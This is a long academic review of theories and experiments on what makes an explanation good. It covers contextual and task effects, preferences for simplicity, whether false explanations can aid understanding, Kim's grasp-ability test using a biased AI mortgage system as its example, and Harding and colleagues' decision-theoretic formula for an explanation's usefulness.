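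In another case, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that the factory routinely tests its watches this way, they rated the explanation "because the hammer hit it" as less informative, relevant and good, but they didn't change their minds about whether it was true. A flaw in the glass would then be a better explanation, because it would distinguish this watch from those that survive the test.

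The people in the watch study therefore distinguished a correct explanation from a good one without any training in philosophy. But the result doesn't settle whether Lewis or van Fraassen has the better account of the distinction. Lewis could say that the hammer is still part of the causal history but no longer worth mentioning, while van Fraassen could say that the question has changed from why the watch broke at all to why this watch broke when others don't.

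Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, studied how speakers explain an event when they know what the person asking already knows. If a house exploded because of a gas leak and a lit match, someone who already knows about the leak should hear about the match. In two experiments, speakers tended to cite the necessary condition that the person asking didn't know about. In the second, they also gave different explanations of the same event to people they believed knew different things.

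"High self-monitors", people who pay close attention to how they come across and adjust their behaviour to suit, were no more likely than others to adapt their explanations, and may have been less likely to. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected them to adapt the most. The experiments measured what speakers said, so they don't show whether the enquirers understood the event any better.

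In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students tailored their explanations to the researcher's apparent interests. This supports Hilton's theory, but it also means participants in other studies may give the answers they think the experimenter wants.

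### The same question with a different task

The studies of listeners' knowledge leave open whether the task matters when everybody knows the same things. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, tested this in three online experiments. In the first, 412 people read about 16 fictional organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface during the day. Light-seeking receptors control its movement, and spending time at the surface helps it replenish its oxygen. Participants then rated one of four explanations of why a particular specimen rises, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good):

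- **Category:** it is a glenta, and glentas rise to the surface during the day.
- **Mechanism:** its receptors make it rise.
- **Function:** rising helps it replenish its oxygen.
- **Circular:** some things can rise to the surface.

After each rating, most participants had to predict whether a hidden organism also rose to the surface. Depending on their group, they first learned whether it was a glenta, had the receptors, or needed to replenish its oxygen. They knew beforehand which kind of clue they would get. The researchers had told them to rate how good each explanation was, not whether it was true.

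The second experiment had 496 participants, who played the part of a museum assistant. They had to work out how to group the exhibits, what produced their traits, or what the traits were for. Each question also spelled out the contrast, for example by asking why a refrigerator lowers its temperature when food is about to go bad, as opposed to not lowering it. The average ratings for the two most popular kinds of explanation were:

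| Experiment | Task | Mechanism | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict from causes | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| 1 | Predict from functions | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| 2 | Identify causes | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| 2 | Identify functions | 6.19 | 7.52 |

In both experiments, changing the task reversed which explanation people rated higher, much as the householder and the physics student need different explanations of the same power cut. The second experiment kept the contrast class fixed, so a change in it can't account for the result. In van Fraassen's terms, the task seems to have changed the relevance relation.

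The effects were small. In the first experiment, whether the task matched the explanation accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of each kind of explanation. People who were about to make predictions from category membership rated the category explanation 4.03 on average, but they rated the mechanism explanation 7.46, as high as people who were about to make predictions from causes did. Part of the difference in the table therefore comes from people marking down explanations that suited the other task. The memory check in the second experiment also excluded 317 people, nearly two-fifths of participants. However, participants had little at stake in explanations about glentas, and someone whose lights have gone out may care more about getting the right kind of answer.

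A task might change how people rate explanations merely by drawing their attention to certain facts. To test this, Vasilyeva and colleagues had some of the 246 participants in their third experiment play a guessing game, in which they learned that either causes or functions were the better clues. Others played a shopping game that made causes or functions just as noticeable but not useful. The shopping game had no effect on the ratings. In the guessing game, ratings of explanations by mechanism averaged 7.97 when causes were the better clues and 6.78 when functions were. Ratings of explanations by function hardly changed. The difference between the two games was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that usefulness matters more than attention. Participants also guessed what the study was about, and their guesses did not predict their ratings, which makes it less likely that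 they were trying to please the experimenters.

An earlier study by Chin-Parker and Bradner found that context affects which explanations people give but not how they rate them. Vasilyeva and colleagues suspect that the two studies' results differ because their methods did. In the earlier study, people had to explain a video clip without being asked a specific why-question, and they rated explanations only after producing and choosing some of their own.

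The researchers suggest that tasks could limit what counts as relevant, a limit that Kitcher and Salmon found missing from van Fraassen's theory. This works for someone repairing a refrigerator, but less well for an astrologer, whose task is to draw up horoscopes and who would still find the stars relevant to Kennedy's death.

Vasilyeva and colleagues also accept that their results fit theories like Railton's, on which the task would determine only which parts of a complete explanation people want to hear. According to *Non-philosophers' Judgements of Metaphysical Explanations are Context-Sensitive*, many have concluded that causal explanation itself varies with context because people's judgements of causal explanations do. The glenta experiments don't support that conclusion. All the participants had already read that the receptors make the glenta rise and that rising helps it get oxygen,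 and they then rated how good they found each answer.

### One illness or two

People also have preferences among explanations that don't depend much on the listener or the task. In an example from *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Chris is extremely tired and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms. Alternatively, insomnia could explain the tiredness and something else could explain the weight loss.

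Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments on how people choose between explanations, treating the one with fewer causes as simpler. When nothing else differed, people preferred simpler explanations and more probable ones. When simplicity and probability conflicted in simulated medical diagnoses, participants didn't accept the more complex explanation until the probabilities favoured it by about four to one.

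This preference for a single cause can lead to wrong diagnoses. Suppose a patient's symptoms are twice as likely to be caused by two illnesses together as by one illness alone, and there are no other possibilities. A doctor who always diagnoses the single illness will be wrong about two in three such patients. Her diagnosis may seem to her a better explanation, but it would be a poor guide to treatment.

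The preference for simpler explanations may make more sense when people don't know the probabilities. Lombrozo concluded that people then use simplicity to estimate them. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may assume diseases are rare, and so expect one disease to be more likely than two. On this account, people prefer the simpler diagnosis partly because they think it is more likely to be correct, and not only because it is easier to understand or use.

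People don't always prefer simpler explanations, either. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults chose between simple and complex explanations. They preferred the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in Chris's case. The preference was modest when either one cause or two jointly sufficient causes could explain a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure.

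### Explanations that somebody has to act on

People's ratings of an explanation may not reflect what it would help them do. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring usefulness, because its 590 participants had to choose an explanation for a teammate who was about to act on it.

Participants played a game with a teammate and two switches. The blue switch came on 80 per cent of the time and the orange one 20 per cent. In one version, the team scored a point only if both switches came on, and in the first round both did. The teammate, who didn't know the odds, could turn on one switch by hand in the next round. Before choosing, she asked why they had scored. Participants could answer that the blue switch came on, that the orange switch came on, or that both explanations were equally good.

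Both explanations are true, but they could lead the teammate to do different things. If she turns on the blue switch, the team scores only if the orange one comes on by itself, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If she turns on the orange switch, their chance is 80 per cent. "Because the orange switch came on" is therefore more useful. In another version, either switch being on was enough to lose the team a point, and the teammate could turn one off. Mentioning the blue switch then helped more, because turning it off gave the team an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

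Kirfel and colleagues varied the rules of the game across twelve conditions and found that people tended to choose explanations that pointed to the best action. A model in which speakers cared only about being useful had a correlation of 0.61 with participants' choices, compared with 0.47 for a model in which they cared only about accuracy. The teammate in the game was fictional, so the study did not test whether a real one would have acted on the explanations. Three of the researchers, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, later built a formal theory on the same idea in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* (2025), but did not report a new experiment.

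Zhou, Besch and colleagues, in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), measured what happened when people used explanations. Fifty people wrote directions to a hidden treasure on each of 24 maps, for a partner who could see only a small area at a time. The researchers used a language model to turn each set of directions into a plan, which a simulated player tried to follow. For each map, they picked good, medium and bad directions based on how reliably and quickly the simulated player reached the treasure and how often it had to replan.

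Another 50 people looked at the maps and rated how helpful the directions were. Each rise in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, added about 18 points on a 100-point scale. A further 150 people used the directions to search for the treasure, and 50 searched without any. Directions shortened the route by nearly eight steps on average, and each rise in quality shortened it by between three and four steps.

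On average, the directions that people rated more highly also helped more. Better directions consistently got higher ratings, but how much they shortened the route varied from map to map. The raters could see the whole map, unlike the people who had to find the treasure.

These were explanations of how to do something, and the result may not apply to explanations of why something happened. Someone following bad directions soon discovers the mistake, but a doctor who prefers the simpler diagnosis may not learn for months that it was wrong, and until then it may still seem the better explanation.

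## Whether a good explanation may be false (2002 to 2023)

Teachers often give explanations that they know to be false. Gaszczyk describes Bill, who tells his primary school class that human beings descended from apes. Bill knows that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor, which he believes was not an ape. He thinks the full story would be too hard for his pupils to follow, and the simple version does help them understand something about evolution. Jane, who teaches biology students at a university, spends a semester on the full story. Her lectures are correct but would be useless to Bill's class. Perhaps, then, an explanation can be good for an audience even if it is incorrect.

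The example is not ideal, because many biologists would call the shared ancestor an ape, which makes Bill's sentence true. The sentence is false, though, if the pupils take it to mean that we descended from chimpanzees or gorillas, as some probably do. Gaszczyk's other example is less open to dispute. Monica, a physics teacher, tells her class that electrons travel around the nucleus in circular orbits. This is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which she knows is wrong.

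### Explaining as sharing knowledge

On Achinstein's theory, neither teacher has given a good explanation, because a good explanation must be correct and the audience must come to know that it is. Humans did not descend from chimpanzees, so no audience can know that they did.

Turri, in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, focuses instead on the speaker, proposing that an explanation should express the speaker's understanding. He supports this with how people talk. If someone asks you why a fire started, you can decline to answer by saying that you don't understand it, but it would be odd to decline because fires depress you. It also sounds absurd to offer an explanation of the fire while admitting that you don't understand it.

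Turri also has an argument that connects explanation to truth:

- People should assert only what they know.
- An explanation consists of assertions that answer questions such as why or how something happened.
- Understanding consists in knowing the answers to such questions.

If this is right, explaining is a special kind of asserting that requires a special kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006) noted in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* that philosophers of science had rarely doubted that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

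The observations about talk don't count against Bill, who understands evolution and could truthfully say so. They are more of a problem for Stella, the creationist who lectures on evolution without believing in it. Only the argument about knowledge counts against Bill. Turri leaves open whether his norm is a strict rule or a strong tendency with exceptions, and a teacher who simplifies for children would be an obvious candidate.

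### Putting the audience in a position to understand

Gaszczyk's own rule is that a person should offer an explanation of something only if it puts the audience in a position to understand that thing. Jane would break this rule by giving her lectures to Bill's class, even though every sentence in them is true.

Stella satisfies the rule, because her students come to understand evolution. Someone who thinks explainers must believe what they say could reply that she silently adds "according to the theory of evolution" to each sentence, and so believes what she says. Gaszczyk answers that her students can't hear the added words and will naturally assume she is speaking for herself. It is also unclear which words she adds. They can't be "according to the best available evidence", since she doesn't think the scientific evidence is the best available.

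Everything Stella says is true, however, so her case shows at most that explainers needn't believe their explanations. Only Bill's case bears on whether a good explanation can be false. His claim that humans descended from apes would be false even with an unspoken "according to the theory of evolution" in front of it.

Gaszczyk accepts that people could call Bill insincere, but that is different from calling him a liar. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska, 2024) reports three experiments in which people read about speakers who knowingly gave false explanations. Participants were more likely to call the same words a lie if the speaker meant to deceive than if the speaker meant to teach. This suggests that people excuse a teacher's falsehoods, though an excusable explanation isn't necessarily a good one.

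If false explanations can be good, something has to rule out creationism, which Stella might have taught instead. Gaszczyk says that creationism doesn't give even a partial understanding of evolution, because understanding has to be grounded in facts. He takes from de Regt and Victor Gijsbers the proposal that a false theory can meet this requirement if it leads to correct predictions, practical applications and better science. Newton's theory of gravity does all three, though it is false by the standards of Einstein's. By the same test, "humans descended from apes" is better than "humans descended from frogs". Both are false, but a child who believes the first will correctly expect our skeletons to look more like a gorilla's than a frog's.

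### Falsehoods that scientists keep

Gaszczyk's argument depends on a kind of understanding that can include falsehoods, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin had already defended. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), she argues that factivism, the view that the statements expressing an understanding must be true, is too restrictive. She thinks factivism would force us to deny that much of modern science gives us any understanding, because science relies on models that are strictly false.

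A standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ units of gas, with a constant $R$:

$$PV = nRT$$

The law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists. Scientists also have a more realistic equation, in which $a$ allows for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for their size:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

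A false explanation can be harmless for one task and dangerous for another. Suppose an engineer wants to know why the pressure in a sealed tank of air rose by a tenth when the tank warmed from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius. Under the ideal gas law, which is an approximation, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, which also rose by about a tenth, from 293 to 323 kelvin. At ordinary pressures, a more realistic equation gives almost the same answer and makes the reason harder to see. For carbon dioxide close to turning liquid, though, the ideal gas law would be badly wrong.

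Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, makes the stronger claim that scientists *ought* to neglect what a good model leaves out, because too much information hides the patterns that help us understand. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, agrees and adds that a model's false assumptions help because they are false. For example, biologists explain cooperation between species, and political scientists explain cooperation between governments, by assuming that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success. If a biologist replaced this assumption with the real genetics of two cooperating species, the account would be more accurate about those species but would no longer show what they have in common with cooperating governments.

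Potochnik also says the assumption is informative, because it indicates that the real method of inheritance doesn't disturb the pattern. This seems to help her opponents, since that information is true. Strevens, for example, holds that an idealised model correctly shows which factors make no difference. Potochnik grants that reading models this way can preserve a truth requirement, and that explanations need to be accurate in some respects. But she objects that this reading makes it hard to see why scientists keep simple models when they have more accurate ones.

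### What the child gets right

Strevens's reply works for scientists, who know which parts of a model to discount, but an eight-year-old doesn't know which parts of Bill's lesson to discount. In *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, Ross (2021) defends factivism in a way that also covers the child.

Ross starts with a man from Espoo, a Finnish city next to Helsinki, who tells a London bartender that he comes from Helsinki. This is false, but it leads the bartender to believe correctly that he is Finnish and used to cold winters. "Espoo" would have told the bartender less. In the same way, a child who believes that humans descended from apes will probably pick up several truths:

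- Humans have ancestors that were not human.
- Those ancestors were hairy and sometimes walked on two legs.
- Humans and apes have a lot in common.
- Humans came to be as they are through gradual change.

Ross argues that the child's understanding consists entirely of truths like these. Suppose two children both believe the false sentence, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks there were apes one evening and humans the next morning. The first child understands evolution better because she has a true belief that the second lacks. Now suppose two children already believe all four truths, and someone tells one of them that humans descended from apes. If she believes it but learns nothing else, she does not seem to understand evolution any better than the other child does.

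Ross says the same about idealised models. Crows on an island in British Columbia open whelks by dropping them onto rocks from about five metres. A biologist's model treats all the crows' flight as horizontal, which is plainly wrong. A reader who doesn't notice the mistake can still learn that five metres is a good compromise between the effort of flying higher and the chance of breaking the shell.

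This account of what the child understands is convincing, but it doesn't show that Bill's explanation was bad. Ross agrees that it is often right to tell beginners things that aren't strictly true, because this can be the best way to convey true beliefs. Gaszczyk could therefore accept that all understanding consists of truths and still say that Bill put his class in a position to understand. Gaszczyk would still disagree with Achinstein, who requires the explanation itself to be correct.

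Bill may not have needed a falsehood. Ross compares Bill's sentence with one about "a common hominid ancestor", which few eight-year-olds could follow. But Bill could have said that people and chimpanzees are very distant cousins. Most children know what cousins are, and this version wouldn't leave them wondering why there are still apes if apes turned into people. Monica has less choice, because there is no easy way to picture what electrons really do. Gaszczyk also cites research suggesting that students who learn Bohr's model first may find it easier to understand more accurate models later.

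### The feeling of having understood

Bill's pupils really learn something. But if an explanation only had to seem helpful to its audience, a soothing or persuasive falsehood could be a good explanation. Kim raises this problem for every pragmatic theory. If the aim were only to make cancer doctors trust a computer's diagnoses, an explanation that hypnotised them would be good enough.

*Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) argues that people may not notice when they haven't understood something, because they tend to accept an explanation when it gives them a satisfying feeling of understanding. Galen presumably had this feeling when he blamed melancholy on black bile, and alchemists had it too. Darwin also found natural selection a very satisfactory explanation, and he was right, so the feeling doesn't distinguish true explanations from false ones.

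Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases that psychologists have studied in experiments. One is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people answered questions about common causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Even when they gave odds of between 10,000 and a million to 1, they were wrong at least one time in ten. Other research has found overconfidence in physicists and economists, including when they reason about their own subjects.

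The other bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were. Later, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 per cent showed this bias.

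People usually explain an event with hindsight. When investigators attribute a plane crash to a tired crew, bad weather and a misheard message, the crash seems almost inevitable, even though crews are often tired, the weather is often bad, and most of those flights land safely. This is a problem for Hempel's idea that we understand an event when we see that it was to be expected, because hindsight can make almost anything seem expected. Trout worries that people stop looking for the real causes once they feel they understand.

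These experiments tested answers to factual questions and memories of predictions, not explanations. Trout says there is no reason to think that answers to why-questions are any different. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how often the feeling misleads people. He recommends ignoring the feeling. He thinks only accuracy makes a scientific explanation good, and that a good one is usually at least approximately true. This view rules out the hypnotist, but it also makes the differences between Bill's class and Jane's irrelevant.

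### Kim's test and the refused mortgage

Kim wanted a standard that depends on the audience but not on the audience's feelings. In an example Kim borrows, a climate scientist tells her young son that the Earth has warmed because of greenhouse gases. He believes her, but when someone asks him why, he can only repeat her words. To find out whether he understands, she could ask what would have happened if greenhouse gases had not increased.

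Kim calls this approach the "grasp-ability test". An explanation is good to the extent that it enables the audience to understand that one thing is so because of another, and there are three conditions for such understanding:

1. The audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
2. The content of the explanation is reasonably accurate.
3. The audience doesn't get the answers right by luck.

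Kim applies the test to a black applicant whose bank refused him a mortgage on an AI system's recommendation. He knows the bank has recently been approving fewer black applicants, and he accuses it of discrimination. To investigate, the bank submits ten fake applications as good as his, five from white applicants and five from black applicants. The system accepts all five white applicants but only two of the black ones. The bank then finds that the system had linked African American names to postal areas with high poverty, and poverty to loan repayment, and it gives the applicant this explanation.

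The test question is what would have happened if the mortgage applicant's name had sounded more like a white person's. He should answer that he would have been more likely to get the mortgage. Since there are only two options, he could guess correctly half the time. Kim therefore suggests asking several questions or variations of the same one. Somebody who guessed on five such questions would get them all right only about 3 per cent of the time.

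Suppose the bank had instead told him that his income was slightly too low. He might have found this easy to accept and gone home satisfied that he understood the decision, but he would have failed the test, because he would have said that a different name would have made no difference. Or suppose the bank had blamed an employee who reads the names and turns down most black applicants. He would have answered the question about his name correctly, but the explanation would have failed the accuracy condition, because it doesn't match how the system works.

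The test rules out both falsehoods without relying on how the applicant feels. It also requires more truth than Kim's word for the accuracy condition, "moderate", might suggest, because somebody has to know the right answers to the what-if questions to mark the test. Ptolemy answered one such question when he said that the pattern of lengthening and shortening days would be upset if the Earth were not at the centre of the universe. He was wrong, but an examiner who shared his astronomy would have marked his answer correct.

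### Where the test is vague

Kim says the what-if questions must be relevant to the context but doesn't say who should choose them. If the bank chose only questions about income, the false explanation about income might do well. The applicant might also want to know whether he would have got the mortgage if he had kept his name but lived in a richer area. The bank's explanation mentions both names and areas but doesn't make clear what the system would do if one counted in his favour and the other against him, so whether the explanation passes depends on whether his question is included.

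"Reasonably accurate" is just as hard to apply. Kim says an explanation of an AI system should correspond to the system's internal workings but need not be strictly true, and gives the evolution lesson for young children as a model. After that lesson, a child could correctly say that our distant ancestors were not human, but might wrongly say that some were chimpanzees. Kim doesn't say how many such mistakes are too many.

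The bank also needs good evidence that its explanation is accurate, and the ten fake applications don't provide much. If the system had rejected three of the ten at random, the chance that all three were from black applicants would have been one in twelve. The case against the system therefore depends mostly on the bank's further investigation, which Kim doesn't describe in detail.

Kim admits that no minimum score is right for every context, and suggests that regulators could set one for each field. Scientists similarly agreed to treat a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But a score that only counts correct answers gives every question equal weight. If the applicant is deciding whether to take the bank to court, the question about his name matters more to him than a dozen questions about how the system treats income.

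## Putting a number on usefulness (1980 to 2025)

To suit the mortgage applicant, a score would have to account for what he can do next and how much each choice could cost him. Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, who work in philosophy and psychology at Stanford University, proposed a formula of this kind in 2025. They built on two earlier theories that describe how an explanation changes what a person knows, but not what the person wants to do.

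### Making a fact less surprising

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that nobody can tell whether one sentence explains another without considering what the listener knows. His main requirement is that an explanation should make the fact more probable, judged by what the listener believed before learning of it. In one of his examples, someone notices that Victoria is tanned and hears that she has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. Suppose this friend would have given her a 10 per cent chance of being tanned, or an 80 per cent chance if he had known about the holiday. Gärdenfors measures the explanatory power of the holiday, X, by how much it raises the probability of the tan, E:

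$$P^-(E \mid X) - P^-(E) = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

The minus sign on the P marks the friend's probabilities before he saw Victoria.

Faye objects that explanations don't raise probabilities in this way. If he finds one morning that his dahlias have wilted, he is already certain of it, and hearing about a frost in the night can't make him more so. But Gärdenfors sets that certainty aside, much as van Fraassen does when he ranks answers, and considers how likely the wilting would have seemed beforehand. A frost makes it much more likely. Faye also objects that Gärdenfors takes account of what listeners know but not of what interests them, and this objection is harder to answer.

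The explanation a listener needs depends on what they already know. In another of Gärdenfors's examples, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job may need to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who already knows that may only need to be told where he worked.

But a fact can raise a probability without explaining anything. A falling barometer makes rain much more likely, so it would have high explanatory power. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, also report a stranger problem, which Halpern had noticed in earlier work with Urszula Chajewska. If the friend doesn't know whether it rained in Lima, "Victoria is tanned and it rained in Lima" counts as an explanation of her tan, and it has the highest possible power because it makes the tan certain.

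### Naming a cause the listener was unsure of

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl solved these problems by defining explanation in terms of causes. They describe a situation with a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, they set a variable to a new value directly and leave the other equations alone. Forcing a barometer's needle upwards doesn't stop the rain, so the falling barometer is not a cause of the rain and has no explanatory power.

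On their basic definition, a statement explains a fact to a listener if it meets four conditions:

1. The listener is sure of the fact.
2. In every situation that the listener considers possible and in which the statement is true, what it describes is a cause of the fact.
3. The statement includes nothing unnecessary.
4. The listener thinks the statement might be true but isn't certain that it is.

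The definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, although Halpern and Pearl say it would be easy to add that.

In one of their examples, two arsonists each drop a lit match and a forest burns down. If either match would have been enough, naming one arsonist explains the fire. If it took both matches, and the listener thinks that lightning or a campfire might have been involved instead, the explanation has to name both arsonists, because naming only one would leave the listener looking for the other cause.

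The second condition is strict enough that the holiday alone doesn't fully explain Victoria's tan, since she might have had a cloudy holiday and gone to a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation, with a "goodness" equal to the probability that it was a cause, given that it happened. If the friend is 90 per cent sure, given Victoria's tan, that a holiday in the Canaries would have been sunny, the goodness is 0.9.

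By this measure, oxygen can be a very good partial explanation of a forest fire, provided the listener had a tiny doubt that any was present. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure explanatory power, which is low for oxygen because oxygen is nearly always present and fires are rare. They admit that they have no way to combine goodness, power and the probability that an explanation is true. None of the three depends on what the listener wants. The same explanation would get the same scores for Mr Johansson's doctor and his lawyer if they had the same beliefs, even though the doctor has to treat him and the lawyer has to decide whether to sue his employer.

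### A speaker who tries to be useful

Harding and colleagues challenge the fourth condition with an example adapted from Faye. A thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, asks Alice why. Bob knows that the house was thatched and that it hadn't rained, but he doesn't know what makes houses catch fire. "Because it had a thatched roof" could be the best answer, even though it mentions only something he already knew.

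Halpern and Pearl could reply that the real explanation is the causal link between thatch and fire, which is new to Bob. Their more general definition lets an explanation include causal information, but it also requires a fact the listener doesn't know. That requirement fits poorly with their own use of the Johansson example, where someone who knows about Johansson's job needs only the causal link.

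Harding and colleagues drop the condition that good explanations contain something new, because they think it should follow from what makes an answer useful. To show how, they use a mathematical framework called rational speech acts, which linguists and psychologists developed from Grice's ideas about cooperative conversation. It involves two imaginary listeners and a speaker.

When the literal listener hears "E because X", he rules out every possibility in which X was not a cause of E, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others as they were. In a version of the tan example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, a longer paper by the same three researchers, Alice comes back tanned from Rome. Bob knows that she would be tanned if she had been to a tanning salon, or if she had been in Rome and it was sunny. Five combinations of salon, Rome and sun fit her tan. When she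 says "because I was in Rome", only two are left. It was sunny in both, so Bob learns that it was sunny even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

The literal listener also has a "decision problem", which is a set of possible actions and the payoff of each in every situation he considers possible. After updating his beliefs, he tends to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. A parameter in the theory controls how reliably he does so.

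The speaker knows the true situation. She predicts what the literal listener would do after each possible answer, then chooses the answer that would lead to the best outcome for him, allowing for the effort of giving and understanding it.

The pragmatic listener knows that the speaker chooses her words this way, so he can learn from what she leaves out. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. While Charlie is out of the room, Alice has time to name only one cause, and says "because you were late". A literal listener would learn nothing new from this, but a pragmatic listener reasons that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it mattered, so he apologises only for being late.

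### The formula

Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the payoff that the pragmatic listener can expect after hearing it, minus the payoff that he could expect without it:

$$\text{Goodness}(m, w) = \sum_{a} \pi_L(a \mid m)\, R(a, w) \; - \; \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\, R(a, w)$$

Here m is the explanation, w is the actual situation, and R(a, w) is the payoff the listener really gets from action a in that situation, whatever he believes. The first π is the probability that he chooses a after hearing m, and the second is the probability that he chooses a without hearing m.

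A positive value means that the explanation raised the listener's expected payoff compared with no explanation, zero means that it made no difference, and a negative value means that it lowered the payoff.

Suppose the right apology is worth 1 to Bob and the wrong one −1, and he initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Without an explanation, he can only guess, so his expected payoff is 0. "Because you were late" raises his payoff to 1, so its goodness is 1. Unlike Achinstein's definition of a good explanation, this formula can rank two answers that both help.

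### The thatched roof

In the fire example, Bob has to decide whether to replace his own roof. He considers four causal structures equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, it takes both together, or either one is enough. The truth, which Alice knows, is that it takes both. He assumes that whatever caused this fire could cause one at his house. His payoffs are:

| | Thatch alone | Drought alone | Both together | Either one |
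|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | +4 | −1 | −1 |

Keeping the roof is a mistake unless thatch has nothing to do with the fires, in which case Bob saves himself a pointless expense. The original example uses +1 instead of +4. With +1, the expected payoff of keeping the roof is negative before Bob hears anything and stays negative after either answer. A listener who always chose the better option would replace the roof whatever Alice said, so both answers would have a goodness of 0. With the original payoffs, an answer can have a nonzero goodness only if the listener sometimes chooses the worse option.

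The calculation below also simplifies the theory by using the literal listener in place of the pragmatic one. Before he hears an explanation, Bob's expected payoff from keeping the roof is:

$$\frac{-1 + 4 - 1 - 1}{4} = 0.25$$

This is better than 0, so he would keep it. "Because of the drought" rules out "thatch alone" and leaves three equally likely structures:

$$\frac{4 - 1 - 1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

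He still keeps the roof. "Because of the thatch" rules out "drought alone", the only structure in which keeping the roof pays:

$$\frac{-1 - 1 - 1}{3} = -1$$

Now he replaces it. Since the fire really took both causes, keeping the roof gets him −1 and replacing it gets him 0:

| What Alice says | What Bob does | What he gets | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps the roof | −1 | |
| "Because of the drought" | Keeps the roof | −1 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
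| "Because of the thatch" | Replaces the roof | 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

Both answers are true, and each rules out one of the four structures, so they are equally informative about what causes fires. Only the answer about thatch helps Bob. The answer about the drought even makes him more confident in a bad decision, since his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67 while his actual payoff stays at −1.

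A pragmatic listener would make the same choices. If he heard only about the drought, he would assume Alice would have mentioned the thatch if it mattered, and would keep his roof with even more confidence. The full explanation, "Because of the thatch and the drought together," would help him no more, since it also has a goodness of 1, and it takes longer to say.

Suppose instead that Bob is happy with his roof but is thinking of leaving the area because of the drought. Leaving has a value of 0. Staying has a value of −1, except under "thatch alone", where it has a value of +4. By the same arithmetic, "because of the drought" now has a goodness of 1 and "because of the thatch" has a goodness of 0. The fire and Bob's knowledge of it haven't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the change in his task.

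If Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be facing either decision, each answer is worth 0.5. But if he already knows that the drought was a cause, mentioning it is worth 0, while mentioning the thatch is still worth 0.5. The preference for new information therefore follows from the formula without a separate rule. The formula also gives the right result for the geneticist and the parents in Kim's example.

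### A true answer that does harm

A small change in the payoffs can make a correct explanation worse than useless. Suppose the payoff for keeping the roof under "drought alone" is +2.5 instead of +4. Bob's expected payoff from keeping it is (2.5 − 3) / 4, or about −0.13, so without an explanation he would replace it and get 0. If Alice says "because of the drought", the expected payoff becomes (2.5 − 2) / 3, or about 0.17. He keeps the roof and gets −1, so the goodness of her true answer is −1.

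The answer harms Bob because it removes one of his reasons for caution, the possibility that thatch alone causes fires, and leaves out the reason that remains. It harms him only when the payoff is between 2 and 3. Above 3, he would have kept the roof anyway, and below 2, he replaces it despite the answer. Whether a correct explanation harms him can therefore depend on the price of a new roof. The speaker the theory describes would never give this answer when she could name the thatch, but a real neighbour easily might.

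### When nobody knows what the listener wants

Speakers often don't know why someone is asking for an explanation. Harding and colleagues suggest that the speaker should then imagine the listener playing a "manipulation game". The listener picks one thing to change before the circumstances are drawn at random according to their prior probabilities. He wins a point if changing that thing would change whether the fact being explained occurs. An explanation is good if it helps him choose well.

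Suppose that 20 per cent of houses are thatched and that there is a drought 80 per cent of the time. If it takes both to start a fire, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, and changing the drought makes a difference only if the house is thatched. If either is enough, it is the other way round, because changing one cause makes no difference when the other is present. The chances of winning are:

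| What the listener changes | Both together | Either one |
|---|---|---|
| The roof | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The drought | 0.2 | 0.8 |

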